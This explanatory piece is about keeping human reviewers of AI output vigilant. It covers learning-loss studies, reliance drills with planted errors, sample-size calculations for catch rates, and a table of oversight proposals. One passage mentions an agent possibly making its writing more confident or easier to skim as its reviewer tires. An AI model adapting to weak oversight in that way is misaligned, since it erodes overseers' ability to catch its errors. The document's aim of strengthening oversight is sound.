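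Hand-flying on a clear day mainly exercises the skills that Casner and colleagues found intact. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the map display gets little practice at working out where the aircraft is. An insurance office would make the same mistake if it had clerks write their own letters while the AI still decided the claims, because writing letters would not make them better at judging whether a policy covers the damage.

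### Students and programmers who never learned to check

Practice can preserve only skills that people already have. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects people who are still learning a skill. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version of it, or only their books and notes. The researchers gave the tutoring version the solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without revealing the answer. The students then took an exam without AI.

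| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were helping. Students often asked the plain chatbot for the answer, and those who used it did not realise that they had learned less. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but the large advantage it gave students in practice did not carry over to the exam. Unlike the plain chatbot, it had the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

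Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about *debugging*, or finding out why code fails, a skill they would need to check an AI's code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, so they had more practice at debugging. Those with the assistant finished coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

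Scores varied with how people used the assistant. The average was below 40% among those who had it write all the code, gradually handed it more of the work, or repeatedly asked it to fix their bugs. It was at least 65% among those who asked only conceptual questions, requested explanations along with the code, or generated code and then asked about it until they understood it. People who asked only conceptual questions were also faster than everyone except those who had the assistant write all the code, so learning did not always take much longer.

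These patterns come from groups of two to seven people who chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked good questions may simply have been better at learning. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. But both experiments found a loss after a short period of use, and neither group was losing an old skill. An employer who gives new clerks an AI on their first day may never have a clerk who can decide claims without it.

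### Testing people who review AI

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose giving people AI advice that contains a deliberate mistake to test whether they recognise it. The paper discusses how these *reliance drills* might work with healthcare professionals and argues that they should become a standard part of risk management, but it does not test whether they keep people vigilant.

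Hunter and colleagues consider people over-reliant if they trust the AI when they would have decided better alone. By that definition, missing a planted error does not prove over-reliance, because the person might have made the same mistake without any advice. A drill with planted errors therefore works best alongside some unassisted work on similar cases.

If a clerk misses many planted errors but decides similar claims well alone, more practice at deciding claims won't solve the problem. A clerk who also does badly alone needs training. Scheduled unassisted work can show which clerks need training, as well as giving them practice.

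The planted mistakes also have to resemble the AI's real ones. Crude errors would be too easy to spot, like a fake bomb that appears to float above the tray, so reviewers' scores would be misleadingly high. The experiments with letters suggest that practice in finding one kind of error may not help reviewers find another, although reviewing a claim is very different from looking for a T. One good source would be mistakes that the AI has made and reviewers have missed, such as refusals that customers later overturned on appeal.

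### How many errors to plant

Suppose that an AI drafts decisions on insurance claims and 1 draft in 100 is wrong. A manager wants to know a clerk's catch rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If *c* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of planted errors, the usual approximation for the margin of error is:

1.96 × √[*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*]

Setting this to 0.10 and solving for *n* gives:

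*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*)/0.10² ≈ 384 × *c*(1 − *c*)

The result is largest at a catch rate of 50%, where it rounds up to 97. A clerk who catches about 80% of errors would need only 62, but the manager doesn't know the catch rate in advance, so 97 is the safe choice.

Planting errors is worthwhile because the AI makes so few natural ones that an expert would have to recheck about 9,700 drafts to find 97. The AI's error rate is not part of the formula, but it also limits how quickly the manager can plant errors without changing the job. The table assumes the clerk reviews 200 drafts a day, including the planted ones.

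| Share of drafts with planted errors | Working days to reach 97 | Share of all drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 49 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 10 | 6.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 10.9% |

A one-week test would make errors about eleven times as common as usual. Because of the rare-target effect, the clerk would probably catch a larger share of them than in an ordinary week, so the manager would overestimate the normal catch rate. Evans and colleagues spread their 50 cancer cases over nine months to avoid this. If the manager planted errors at 5% all year, that rate would become normal and the score would reflect the clerk's actual working conditions, but the clerk would spend about a twentieth of each day on planted errors.

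Detecting drift takes more planted errors, because both the earlier and the later estimate are uncertain. To measure a change in the catch rate to within ten percentage points, the manager would need up to 193 planted errors in each period. Measuring four kinds of error separately would take four times as many. A small office could instead pool its results. Planting five errors for each of twenty clerks would give a reasonable estimate of the team's average, though it would reveal very little about any one clerk.

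The manager should track the false override rate too, since a clerk could catch every planted error by rejecting every draft. This rate is easier to measure because most drafts are right, and an expert needs to recheck only the ones the clerk changed. Before a decision reaches a customer, the software must also remove any planted error the clerk missed.

### Which proposals anyone has tested

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs, and they want employers as well as developers to counteract this. They suggest that people who miss planted errors, which they call *canaries*, could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also propose that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that whoever approves an AI's output should not benefit from its approval.

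Most of this inventory comes from earlier research, but two of the proposals for monitoring reviewers are new. The first tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The second tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which might mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight. The table compares the main proposals with the evidence covered so far.

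| Proposal | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | Improved detection of similar targets in short visual searches. Airports use them routinely, but with little public evidence on results. |
| Regular work without AI | Aviation regulators recommend hand-flying. Colonoscopists who alternated between working with and without AI got worse in Poland but not in Japan, and neither study assigned the practice at random. |
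| Recording a decision before seeing the AI's | Reduced overreliance in single sessions, but people also rejected more good advice. |
| Training in how to evaluate AI output | Physicians who had taken an AI course still followed planted errors. The trial had no untrained group. |
| Monitoring review times and override rates | Can reveal a change in behaviour, but does not show whether the reviewer or the AI has changed. |
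| The two new monitoring measures | None yet. |

None of these tests followed reviewers of a modern AI agent for months, with some randomly assigned to a programme meant to keep them checking. The case for planted errors is therefore strongest as a way to measure the catch rate. It is a reasonable guess, based on much simpler tasks, that planted errors also keep the catch rate high in this kind of work.

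Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Airport screeners can be sent for retraining if they score low, so they have a reason to look for badly edited images. Reporting results only for whole teams would weaken that incentive, but it would also hide which reviewers have stopped checking.

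Planted errors could also protect the AI's training, because training on the approvals of tired reviewers may reward whatever reads smoothly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to audit approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. Developers could give less weight to approvals from reviewers who missed most of the planted errors.
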